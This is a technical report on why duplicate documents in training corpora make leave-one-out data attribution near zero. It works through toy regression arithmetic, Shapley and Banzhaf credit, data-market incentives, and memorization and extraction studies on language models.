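# Why Removing One Copy Changes Nothing: Duplicate Training Data and Leave-One-Out Attribution

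## What leave-one-out attribution measures and what counts as a duplicate

Training-data attribution means estimating how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method, called leave-one-out attribution, is to remove one text from the training set, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models. The comparison is fairly easy to interpret when the removed text contains something no other text does, but much harder when the training set contains many copies of the same text, which is normal for text from the web.

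Suppose a news agency reports that a cargo ship, the Maren Holt, ran aground off the Danish port of Esbjerg, and forty newspapers publish the report on their websites. A developer trains a language model on a crawl of the web that includes all forty pages. When someone types "The Maren Holt ran aground off", the model continues with "Esbjerg". If the developer deletes one of the pages and retrains, the new model still continues with "Esbjerg", because it has learned the sentence from the other thirty-nine. By the leave-one-out measure, the deleted page contributed nothing. The same test would give zero for each of the other pages, even though the model learned the name of the town from these forty pages.

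The ship example is invented, but news outlets commonly reprint articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a collection of news pages, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Of the 12,243 groups of copies, 7,550 spanned two outlets and 165 spanned 11 to 50. The sample held about 28% of the collection, so the real groups are probably larger.

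### The leave-one-out effect

Any attribution starts with a choice of what to explain and what to credit. The thing to explain, called the target, is a number computed from the finished model, such as the probability of "Esbjerg" after that prompt, the loss on a passage (how poorly the model predicts its words), or a score for the answer to a question. The thing to credit can be anything from one token (a word or piece of a word) to a whole domain of training data. Most of the literature credits single training examples, according to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In a web corpus, an example is usually a page or part of one.

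Training also involves chance. The software sets the model's starting weights at random and sorts the data into random batches, so two runs on identical data end in different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the target as a random quantity with a distribution over training runs. The leave-one-out effect compares two averages:

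> leave-one-out effect of example i = E[ f(D) ] − E[ f(D without i) ]

Here D is the training set, f(D) is the value of the target for a model trained on D, and E is the average over training runs. If "Esbjerg" has an average probability of 0.92 when the page is in the training set and 0.91 when it is not, the effect is 0.01.

When the target is a loss, a helpful example has a negative effect because it lowers the loss. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, reverse the subtraction so that helpful examples have a positive effect. They also let the rest of the data vary by training many models on random subsets and comparing the models whose subset included the example with those whose subset did not. If the target is the example's own text, either version measures the example's self-influence.

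A leave-one-out effect near zero means only that the average across training runs barely changed, and removing the example may still have changed how much the runs differ. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal moved the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

The formula's most important property for duplicates is that it credits an example only with what it adds to the rest of D. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes this as a split between an example's unique information, which deletion removes, and the information it shares with other examples, which stays in the training set. The paper treats the result as a measurement bias, which seems a little harsh, because the zero for a single ship page is a correct prediction of what happens if that page is removed. It misleads only readers who take it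 to show where the model got the name of the town.

### Three deletions

That other question calls for a bigger deletion. With forty copies in the corpus, the developer has three experiments to choose from:

| Deletion | Ship reports left | What a change in the target would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 39 | This page mattered even though the others were there |
| All copies but one | 1 | Repetition mattered |
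| Every copy | 0 | The content mattered |

The leave-one-out test removes one copy, while deduplication, which developers routinely do before training, removes all copies but one. The pipeline for the open language model Olmo 3, for example, keeps the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A deduplicated corpus still contains the ship story, so the model can still learn the town.

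Removing content from the training data requires removing every copy of it. The cluster deletion effect is the change in the target when a whole duplicate cluster is removed. A duplicate cluster is a set of training texts that someone has grouped because they are copies or near-copies of one another.

"We took it out and nothing changed" could describe any of these experiments, but its meaning depends on which one was run. A model might answer just as well after one copy is removed, assign the town a somewhat lower probability after deduplication, and fail to name it after every copy is removed.

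Removing every copy is also the hardest to carry out, because the developer first has to find them all. If the developer removes thirty-five of the forty pages but misses five lightly rewritten ones, the model may well still output the town. The developer would then have mistaken a partial deletion for a full one, so the definition of a copy matters a good deal.

### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

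Take this sentence from the agency's report: "The cargo ship Maren Holt ran aground off Esbjerg early on Tuesday with 14 crew aboard."

An exact duplicate is identical to it, character for character. A newspaper that pastes in the agency's text unchanged produces one.

A near-duplicate differs from the original by small edits: "ESBJERG, Denmark - The cargo ship Maren Holt ran aground early Tuesday with 14 crew aboard." Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a real example in a standard dataset, where two news texts were the same except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, instead use the term "fuzzy duplicate" for fragments that match an original apart from some missing, replaced or shuffled tokens.

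A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words: "Fourteen sailors were on the Maren Holt when the freighter got stuck near Esbjerg in the early hours of Tuesday." A Danish translation would also count.

The border between near- and semantic duplicates is partly a matter of convention. Meeus and colleagues define a near-duplicate as a text whose distance from the original is above zero and below some threshold, and the researcher picks both the distance measure and the threshold. The choice strongly affects which duplicates are found. Metales and colleagues took 200 news articles and edited each one the way a client newspaper might, cutting the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. Their detector, which compares overlapping five-word sequences, linked 92% of these reprints to the originals. They then had a language model reword the same articles while keeping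 every fact, name and number, and the detector linked none of the rewrites.

Even for ordinary news reprints, the similarity threshold is easy to set badly. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a corpus of Armenian news, lowers the threshold to about 0.72 because the usual 0.8 misses most syndicated reprints.

There may be no fixed border between duplicates and non-duplicates, because what works as a duplicate also depends on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that as models become more capable, differently worded texts with the same meaning start to change the models' weights in the same direction during training.

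Leave-one-out attribution also differs from source criticism because it doesn't matter whether the sources are independent. If two reporters stood on the same beach and wrote separate stories about the Maren Holt, an editor checking the facts would want to count them as two independent witnesses. But if the model can learn "Esbjerg" from either story, each is a substitute for the other in measuring the leave-one-out effect, whether or not one was copied from the other.

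### Why the web holds so many copies

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes how American wire services sent stories through local bureaus, which could edit them, to newspapers, which then cut them to fit the page. One report could therefore appear in many slightly different versions. Digital news aggregators now have a similar effect.

Even in news, duplicates have other causes besides agencies. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the pairs they detected, starting from an AI assistant's draft labels. Of these, 52 were wire copy, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material and 8 were press releases. Another 27 were false matches, all involving shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Outside news, people quote the same passages and mirror whole sites, and software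 generates pages from templates, changing only a city or a date. Crawlers add more copies by visiting the same page repeatedly.

Web collections can contain large amounts of duplicate text. *Olmo 3* describes a collection of 38.7 billion English web pages that had already passed a series of quality filters. Removing exact copies cut it by 67%, to 12.8 billion pages. Removing near-copies cut the remainder by another 23%, to 9.8 billion, so the two steps together removed about three-quarters of the pages. A last step deleted repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from within the surviving pages, which removed 14% of their text.

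A duplication rate from one corpus is a poor guide to another. Arakelyan and colleagues removed 22.4% of their Armenian documents as duplicates, while the same procedure removed 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. They attribute the difference to the habits of Armenian news sites.

Deduplicated training data still contain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out. Shilov and colleagues measured this in SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies in the corpus had, on average, about 3,000 further near-copies with a tenth of their tokens changed.

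Semantic duplicates are harder to count, but they do occur. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of Olmo 3's training data for the questions in four benchmarks. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found many exact duplicates and a few semantic ones.

Developers also put some repetition back on purpose. In *Olmo 3*, web pages about mathematics make up 34.1 billion tokens of the cleaned pool and 152 billion of the final training mix, or about four and a half passes over the same material. To delete "one example" from such a mix, a developer has to remove it from every pass. Otherwise the measured effect will be near zero simply because the model still trains on the example in the other passes.

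### Three reasons for a null result

A leave-one-out effect near zero can come about in three ways, and the number alone does not distinguish them.

The example may be irrelevant, as a page of soup recipes is to the question of where the Maren Holt ran aground. Retraining more times or deleting more soup recipes will not change that.

The effect may also be real but too small to detect against the differences between training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that a stable estimate for one example may require an extremely large number of retrained models. Even with a training set of just 1,024 sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) reports using 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples. Averaging over more runs would solve the problem in principle, but few people could afford to do this for a large language model.

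Deleting an example may also have little effect because other training data supplies what it supplied. This is the redundancy null, and it happened with the forty ship reports. Meeus and colleagues explain, using their random subsets, that if a text has many near-copies, the models trained without it have probably seen some of those copies, so they differ little from the models trained with it. More runs only make the estimate of that small difference more precise. To reveal the effect, the developer has to delete the substitutes too.

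Training points can substitute for one another without being copies if they are similar enough. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a toy classification problem in which the training points fall into clusters. Removing any single point from a cluster of two or more did not move the classifier's decision boundary, so those points all had a leave-one-out value of zero. Only a point alone in its cluster had a nonzero value.

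In a real corpus, noise and redundancy tend to occur together, because copies shrink the effect of removing any one page, and a smaller effect is harder to distinguish from noise. This report covers only null results caused by redundancy, but an experimenter has to rule out irrelevance and noise before attributing a zero effect to redundancy.

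## The arithmetic of removing one copy among many

The redundancy null is easiest to understand in a model small enough to solve by hand, such as the single-weight model below. This model also shows why adding up the effects of single deletions can badly understate the effect of deleting a whole duplicate cluster.

### Ten copies in a ridge regression

Suppose a model predicts whether a text is about a ship that ran aground, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has one weight, w, for the phrase "Maren Holt". The phrase appears in m identical training documents, all labeled 1, and nowhere else. The model's prediction for any text containing the phrase is w, so a w close to 1 means that the model has learned the documents' label.

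The model is a ridge regression: training picks the w that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

> m(1 − w)² + λw²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the minimum is at w = m/(m + λ). With λ = 1, w is 0.5 for one document, 0.667 for two and 0.909 for ten. Each further copy moves w closer to 1, but by less than the one before.

Taking away one of the m copies lowers w by m/(m + 1) − (m − 1)/m, which simplifies to:

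> 1 / (m(m + 1))

Removing a document with no duplicates therefore lowers w by 0.5, while removing one of ten copies lowers it by 1/110, or 0.009. Removing all ten lowers w by 10/11, or 0.909, so the cluster deletion effect is a hundred times the leave-one-out effect even though there are only ten copies.

If the developer removes the ten copies one by one, the first deletion lowers w by 0.009, the fifth by 0.024, the ninth by 0.167 and the tenth by 0.5. More than half of the total effect comes from deleting the last copy, whichever copy that is. Deduplication removes nine of the ten copies, which lowers w by 0.409 and leaves it at 0.5.

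Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate leave-one-out effects, estimate the effect of removing one copy well but greatly underestimate the effect of removing all ten. An influence function measures how w would begin to change if training gave one document slightly less weight, then extrapolates linearly to zero weight. For one of ten copies, the estimate is the model's remaining error on the document, 1/11, divided by m + λ, which is 11 and measures how strongly the data and the penalty resist changes in w. The result is 1/121, or 0.0083, close to the true 0.0091. But the ten estimates add up to only 0.083, while removing all ten copies lowers w by 0.909.

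A more accurate estimate for each copy would hardly help, because nearly all of the error comes from adding the effects up. The ten exact leave-one-out effects sum to 10/110, or 0.091, which is still ten times too small.

This pattern depends on the penalty λ as well as the number of copies. If λ is 100 instead of 1, ten copies bring w only to 0.091. Removing one lowers it by 0.0083, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.091, roughly eleven times as much. The model has learned so little of the phrase that each copy still adds about as much as the one before. The leave-one-out effects are nearly the same under both penalties, 0.009 and 0.008, while the cluster deletion effects are 0.909 and 0.091. Someone who measured only single deletions could not tell a model that relies heavily on the ten documents from one that has barely learned from them.

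A language model has billions of weights and no such simple solution, so the exact numbers will not apply to it. The diminishing returns probably will, at least for text the model has nearly fit.

### Leverage and masking

A long-standing general formula gives the effect of deleting one row of data from a linear regression. It uses the row's residual and leverage. The residual, e, is the row's label minus the model's prediction for it. The leverage, h, is how far that prediction would move if the row's label went up by one. In the ridge example with ten copies, both happen to be 1/11.

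Deleting one row changes the prediction for that row by he/(1 − h). Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove how this grows when a row has identical copies and all of them go at once. In the notation used here:

> deleting one copy: he / (1 − h)
>
> deleting all m copies: mhe / (1 − mh)

When h and e are both 1/11 and m is 10, these formulas give 1/110 and 10/11, as before. The proof is for regression without a penalty, but *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) includes the ridge penalty in its formula for deleting sets of rows.

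The influence-function estimate is h·e, the numerator of the fraction. Omitting the denominator matters little for a single row, because 1 − h is 10/11. For all ten copies, 1 − mh is 1/11, so omitting it makes the estimate eleven times too small. As mh approaches 1, the effect of deleting all the copies grows without limit relative to the effect of deleting one. This happens when the copies contain almost all the training data's information about some feature, as is roughly true of forty reprints about a ship that nobody else wrote about.

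Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the effect of a deletion as a fraction. The numerator is the pull that the deleted rows exerted on the weight, and the denominator is the information that remains to hold the weight in place. In the ridge example, deleting one copy gives a numerator of 1/11 and a denominator of 10. Deleting all ten gives a numerator of 10/11 and a denominator of 1, which is the penalty. The numerator is ten times larger and the denominator is ten times smaller, so the effect is a hundred times larger.

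Adding more terms could improve the influence function's estimate. Hu and colleagues show that the influence function is the first term of an infinite series, and they suggest the second-order version for clusters of similar points. In the ridge example, the second term improves the estimate for the cluster from 0.083 to 0.158, but getting within 10% of the true value would take 25 terms.

The same problem has been known in regression diagnostics for decades as masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to work from the 1980s on finding outliers and describes it as one outlier hiding the effect of another. If two outliers lie side by side, far from the rest of the data, they both pull the fitted line towards them. Deleting either one changes the line very little, because the other still holds it in place.

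Huang and colleagues prove that deleting two points together can change a fit even when their leave-one-out effects add up to almost zero. They fit a line through the origin and move a pair of neighbouring points further and further out. The sum of the two exact leave-one-out effects shrinks towards zero, while the effect of deleting both points tends towards a fixed number that depends on the rest of the data. If the other points have a slope of −1, for instance, deleting the pair changes the slope by about 2.

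Their simulations show that the same problem can arise when the points are not copies. In one, they scattered 1,000 points around a falling line and added ten far to the side, each with its own noise. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the ten points and −0.99 without them. They then tested whether several methods could detect that deleting ten points would reverse the slope's sign. The method that added up exact leave-one-out effects selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points and wrongly predicted that the sign would stay the same. A method that repeatedly deleted the most influential point and refitted the line selected exactly the ten outliers.

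Refitting after each deletion works because it reveals effects that the deleted point had masked. Hu and colleagues also found that it beat a one-time ranking on a regression task, a classification task and a small neural network for handwritten digits. It can still fail on duplicates. If another point has a larger effect on its own than any single copy does, the procedure deletes that point first and never restores it, even when deleting the copies together would have had a larger effect.

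Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this with an algorithm that finds the exact most influential set of a given size, for regressions where the effect takes the form of their fraction. For each simulation design, it matched a brute-force search on all of the more than 10,000 datasets. It took less than a fifth of a second to find the most influential 100,000 points among a million. When applied to a trial of small loans in Mongolia, it showed that the delete-and-refit method had stayed stuck on a worse set as the sets grew. They recommend checking the resulting sets for duplicated records, among other things.

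This is a promising way to find unknown duplicates, because it searches for rows that have a joint effect without comparing their contents. But it depends on the fraction, and a language model's loss doesn't have that form. The search is also unnecessary when a developer already knows that forty pages are copies, since the developer can delete all forty and retrain.

### When any one copy is enough

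In the ridge example, every copy adds a little. In the extreme case, one copy is enough and the others add nothing. Suppose the model outputs the town name Esbjerg exactly when its training data contains at least one of m ship reports. Let the target be 1 if it outputs the name and 0 if it does not.

A copy then makes a difference only when it is added to a training set that contains none of the other m − 1 copies. Its credit depends on how often an attribution method uses such sets.

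Leave-one-out attribution tests a copy by removing only that copy from the full training data. If the data has two or more copies, at least one remains, so the removed copy gets a credit of 0.

In the random-subset comparison described earlier, suppose each example is in a subset with probability p. The chance that a subset contains none of the other m − 1 copies is (1 − p)^(m−1), so that is the copy's average credit. The same calculation applies when researchers estimate self-influence from random subsets.

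The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, gives every subset equal weight. This is equivalent to keeping each example with probability one half, so each of the m copies gets a credit of 1/2^(m−1).

In cooperative game theory, an example's Shapley value is what it adds, on average, to the examples before it in a random order. Only the earliest copy of the ship report adds anything, and each of the m copies is equally likely to be the earliest, so each gets a credit of 1/m.

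| Copies (m) | Leave-one-out | Random subsets, p = 0.9 | Banzhaf | Random subsets, p = 0.1 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.002 | 0.387 | 0.1 |

All of these come from the formula for random subsets. It gives leave-one-out attribution as p approaches 1 and the Banzhaf value when p is one half. Averaging it over every p from 0 to 1 gives 1/m, the Shapley value. A score from random subsets is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports p. With the same data and the same learning process, one of ten copies scores practically zero at p = 0.9 and 0.387 at p = 0.1.

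A low p makes the copies' effect detectable, but the models in such an experiment train on a small fraction of the data. The examples that influence them may not influence the model that the researcher wants to explain.

The methods also differ in the total value they assign to a cluster. Ten copies together receive 0 under leave-one-out attribution, 0.02 under Banzhaf, 3.87 under random subsets with p = 0.1, and exactly 1 under Shapley. Shapley values always add up to the full amount, which is a large part of their appeal for dividing credit or money.

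The main drawback of Data Shapley is the amount of computation it needs, since calculating exact values can require training a separate model on every subset of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids retraining by estimating each example's contribution at every step of a single run. The simplest version of this method scores each example without regard to the others in the batch, while a more detailed version adds an interaction term that lowers the score of an example with many copies.

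### Eight points in four clusters

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* proves the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas for clusters and gives a toy classification problem with eight training points, in clusters of three, two, two and one. Removing any whole cluster makes the classifier get the corresponding test points wrong, but only the single point has a nonzero leave-one-out value. A developer who deleted every point with a value of zero would therefore keep that point and lose the other three clusters.

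Shapley values look much more sensible. If the clusters are equally important, each point in the cluster of three gets a third of that cluster's value, each point in a pair gets half, and the single point gets its cluster's full value. But Shapley values also cause trouble when a developer shrinks the dataset by deleting the lowest-scoring points first, because this removes all three points in the largest cluster before any others. The best order keeps one point from each cluster for as long as possible.

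A fixed list of scores can't represent that order. The three points play the same role, so they get the same score, but the right choice is to delete any two and keep the third, which becomes valuable only once the others are gone.

The paper reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Deleting the images with the lowest Banzhaf values worked better than deleting at random until about half of the images were gone. After that, deletion based on values estimated with 10,000 models did much worse than random deletion. Values estimated with only 1,000 models gave better results, even though they should have been less accurate. This would be surprising if the scores were a good guide to what to delete, but less so if accurate scores reliably cause whole clusters of images to be deleted early.

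The paper's own method chooses the whole set of points to keep at once instead of ranking them individually. It limits how much credit the set can get from any one test example, so adding a second copy of a point already in the set increases the credit only a little. In the clustered toy model, with a suitable limit, the method keeps at least one point from every cluster as long as the set has room.

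### Getting paid for copies

If credit determines payment, people have a reason to make copies. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which proposes a market in training data, considers the simplest case, in which two sellers offer identical data. Leave-one-out attribution gives both zero, even though the data may be very useful, and the paper rejects the method for that reason. The Shapley value gives each seller half the credit. But if one seller lists the same data a second time, that seller's share rises to two-thirds and the rival's falls to one-third.

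An owner with m copies receives m/(m + 1) of the credit when a rival owns the only other copy. If one company had put the Maren Holt report on 39 of its websites and an independent newspaper had published the fortieth page, the company would receive 97.5% of the credit. The Shapley value treats the pages as separate contributors and divides the credit equally among them, regardless of who owns them.

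This also happens with trained models. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which two parties pooled images of handwritten digits to train a classifier. One had images of 0 and 8, and the other had 2 and 8. With each replica the second party added of its dataset, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell.

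Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general result for games in which contributions have diminishing returns and a replica adds nothing once the original is present. In these games, making one replica never lowers an owner's total Shapley value and may raise it, but the owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same.

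The Banzhaf value therefore looks like the safer basis for payment, and for the buyer it probably is. In the all-or-nothing case, an owner with m copies and one rival receives a total of m/2^m, which is 0.5 with one copy, 0.5 with two, and only 0.01 with ten, so the owner gains nothing by copying. But ten copies also cut the rival's credit from 0.5 to 0.001, even though the rival has done nothing. Leave-one-out attribution is harsher. A newspaper with the only report of an event gets full credit for it, and loses all of it as soon as one other site copies the page. Han and colleagues define a rule as robust if the copier can't gain from copying, but an original author would also want to know how much credit they could lose.

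Changing the weights in the formula doesn't solve this, because the owner decides how many units there are to weigh. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) finds that an owner who contributes a batch of data can raise its total value under existing group methods by splitting it among several shell companies. The paper proposes a version of the Shapley value that removes the incentive to split. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that an owner may also duplicate, paraphrase or synthesize data, so that the contents change along with the ownership. It proposes grouping related data first and then crediting the groups.

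If all m ship reports count as one unit, that unit gets a credit of 1 under every method in the table, because no substitutes remain. Dividing that credit among the publishers is a separate question. The difficult part becomes grouping the reports, because a paraphrase left out of the unit is still a substitute, and the original problem returns.

### Causes that were not needed

Philosophers and lawyers call this puzzle overdetermination. Two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. If a cause has to be something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither fire caused the damage, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Yet nothing else set it alight. Each ship report is in the same position as one of the fires.

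One response is to measure how far each event was from being decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, 2004) defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. For one of m ship reports, k is m − 1 because the developer would first have to delete all the others, so its degree of responsibility is 1/m.

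This is also the Shapley value, but only because one copy is enough. The two measures differ in Chockler and Halpern's example of a vote that a candidate wins 11 to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the others became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The Shapley value divides the credit equally among the eleven voters, giving each 1/11.

Suppose a model learns the name of the town only if the corpus contains at least six copies of the report, and it contains eleven. As in the voting example, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 and a Shapley value of 1/11. Its leave-one-out effect is 0 because the remaining ten copies are enough. If the corpus had exactly six copies, each would have a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the six effects would add up to six times the effect of deleting the whole cluster. Adding up leave-one-out effects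 can therefore understate or overstate a cluster's effect, depending on how close the number of copies is to the minimum required for learning.

Researchers often test a fast attribution method by checking how well it matches the results of leave-one-out retraining. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), Karthikeyan K and Søgaard argue that leave-one-out does not deserve to be the gold standard. One of their examples is a classifier with two neighbouring training points. Removing either point barely moves the boundary between the classes, while removing both changes it completely. They argue that it would be misleading to say these points have no influence.

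Another objection in the paper is that leave-one-out scores are unstable. When the researchers trained small image classifiers from different random starting weights, the scores from different runs were almost uncorrelated (0.04 on one set of handwritten characters and 0.01 on the other). This is the noise problem again, and the researchers recommend averaging over runs. The triangles are a harder case because removing one of them would have almost no effect even when averaged over a million runs.

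Averaged over enough runs, though, zero is still a correct prediction of the effect of deleting one copy. A method that gave each of the forty ship pages 1/40 of the credit might be a good basis for sharing out money, but it would wrongly predict the effect of deleting one page. Leave-one-out retraining is almost by definition the right standard for testing methods that claim to predict single deletions.

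The argument against a gold standard holds for anyone who uses the scores to explain where a model's behaviour came from, so the choice of unit depends on what a person wants to know.

Testing methods on larger deletions instead can repeat the same mistake. Hu and colleagues criticize a popular test, the linear datamodeling score, for assuming that a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. They ask whether methods do well on it because they attribute better or because they share that assumption. The assumption can't hold for duplicates. In the all-or-nothing case, a training set with one ship report gives the same target as a training set with ten, but no fixed positive score per report can add up to the same total for both.

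The zero is also correct only while other copies remain in the training data. Suppose all forty newspapers ask the developer about deleting their page. The developer can truthfully tell each one that deleting its page alone would change nothing. But if the developer then grants all forty requests, the model can no longer name the town.

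## How memorization scores change when copies are present

Memorization researchers have measured something close to a leave-one-out effect in real language models. Their measure, self-influence, is how much better a model predicts a text when its training data includes that text. Copies lower a text's self-influence, as expected if the redundancy null holds outside toy examples, but they also make the text easier to extract from the model.

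### Training on random subsets

The direct way to measure self-influence is to retrain the model without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated how many models this would require for an image classifier. Because training runs differ by chance, each image would need about a hundred retrained models to bring the standard deviation of its score down to 0.1. Scoring 50,000 images would therefore require about five million models.

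They made the problem manageable by using every model to score every image:

1. Train many models, each on its own random subset of the training data.
2. Pick an example and sort the models into two groups: the IN models, whose subset included the example, and the OUT models, whose subset did not.
3. Measure how well each model predicts the example, and subtract the OUT group's average from the IN group's.
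4. Sort the same models again for the next example, which takes no further training.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 on subsets of each of two smaller collections. Each subset held 70% of the images in its collection. Larger subsets would have brought the scores closer to true leave-one-out effects but left fewer models in each OUT group.

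The OUT group should show how well a model predicts a text it hasn't trained on. This works if the text has no copies. But suppose the text is one of the forty pages about the Maren Holt, and each subset holds a quarter of the corpus. Although no OUT model trained on this page, each of the other thirty-nine had a one-in-four chance of being in an OUT model's subset. The average OUT model therefore trained on about ten pages about the ship, and the average IN model on about eleven. Both groups complete the sentence with "Esbjerg", so the difference between them is close to zero.

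The subtraction therefore compares eleven copies with ten, but the researcher wanted to compare one with none. Only about one in 75,000 OUT models would have trained on no ship report.

Copies may also have affected one of Feldman and Zhang's main findings. In ImageNet, they found 1,462 test images with at least one training image that strongly influenced how models classified them, and 1,298 of these had only one. They took this as evidence that models need to memorize rare examples, which it probably is. But their method would have missed a test image with three interchangeable matches in the training set. Because each model trained on 70% of the data, each match would score at most 0.09, below their cutoff of 0.15.

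A copy in the test set, by contrast, raises a training example's measured influence. The highest influences found, above 0.4, were almost always between near-duplicates or photos from the same series, with one picture in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Near-duplicates in a news corpus

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, using three corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and English Wikipedia. For each corpus, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. They measured performance as the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly from the preceding ones.

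The highest scores in RealNews went to unusual text, such as tables, mixed languages and a 1937 report entirely in capital letters, which scored 0.65. Reports of specific events tended to score in the middle, such as a story about a suspended student in Texas, which scored 0.28. Articles written from templates scored near the bottom. Two articles about new stock options that differed in little more than the company, the prices and the dates each scored 0.036.

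Zhang and colleagues then searched RealNews for near-duplicates, defined as documents whose token sequences were more than 70% similar. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents had at least one. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and self-influence was −0.39. The researchers attribute this negative correlation to copies in the OUT models' training sets.

A correlation of −0.39 is only moderate, but it probably understates the relationship. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, while by the arithmetic of copies, memorization scores should fall steeply over the first few copies and then stay near zero. The documents also differ in how hard they are to learn, which adds scatter.

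Garbled text also scored low, because even the IN models could not learn it. The difference between the two groups' accuracies is small for both template articles and garbled text, so the researchers used the sum to distinguish them. The sum is high for a template article, because both groups predict it well, and low for garbled text, because both predict it badly.

Redundancy also lowers a training document's influence on other texts. Influences were low for templated articles, which the researchers attribute to many similar training documents splitting the influence. By contrast, one article in the validation set, which the models never trained on, was identical to a training document except for its web address. The training document's influence on that article was 0.378, the same as its self-influence.

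### Extraction rises with the number of copies

Extraction tests give the opposite result from self-influence. They measure what the model can reproduce, regardless of which copy it learned the text from. They need only the trained model and the text, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, while self-influence requires retraining.

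*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early measurement of how repetition affects memorization. It tested GPT-Neo models on sequences from their training data, the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. Each prompt contained all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence, and the sequence counted as extractable if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. The sequences were grouped by how often they occurred in the Pile, from 2 to 900 times, with 1,000 sequences in each group. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few repetitions, and the extractable share rose roughly with the logarithm of the count.

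If the extraction rate rises logarithmically with the number of copies, each doubling adds the same amount, so one copy among many adds little. Going from 1 copy to 128 takes seven doublings, while going from 127 to 128 is only about a hundredth of one. Deleting one of 128 copies would then undo roughly 1/600 of the increase, even though repetition made the text extractable.

Text that appears 900 times on the web includes more boilerplate and number sequences than text that appears twice, and a model might complete these without having memorized them. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the effect was memorization.

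Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) avoided the problem by randomizing how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into a web corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing web documents that already matched them. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The texts inserted zero times are a fair control group, so comparing them with the texts inserted 256 times estimates the average cluster deletion effect. Estimating the leave-one-out effect at 256 copies would have required another group with 255 insertions.

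One of their tests used passages from little-read books and the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. It compared the model's loss on passages from the training data with its loss on passages the researchers had left out. The table gives the chance that a random training passage had a lower loss than a random left-out passage. A model that had memorized nothing would score about 50%.

| Copies in the training data | Inserted passage had the lower loss |
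|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

Judging by these figures, someone who deleted 192 of the 256 copies would see almost no change on this test.

The number of copies needed to see an effect depends on what is measured. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was measurably lower with 4 copies, but verbatim reproduction increased only with 16 or more. The number also depends on the size of the corpus and when the copies appear. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and when Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Identical copies may therefore not be interchangeable if some appear much later in training than others.

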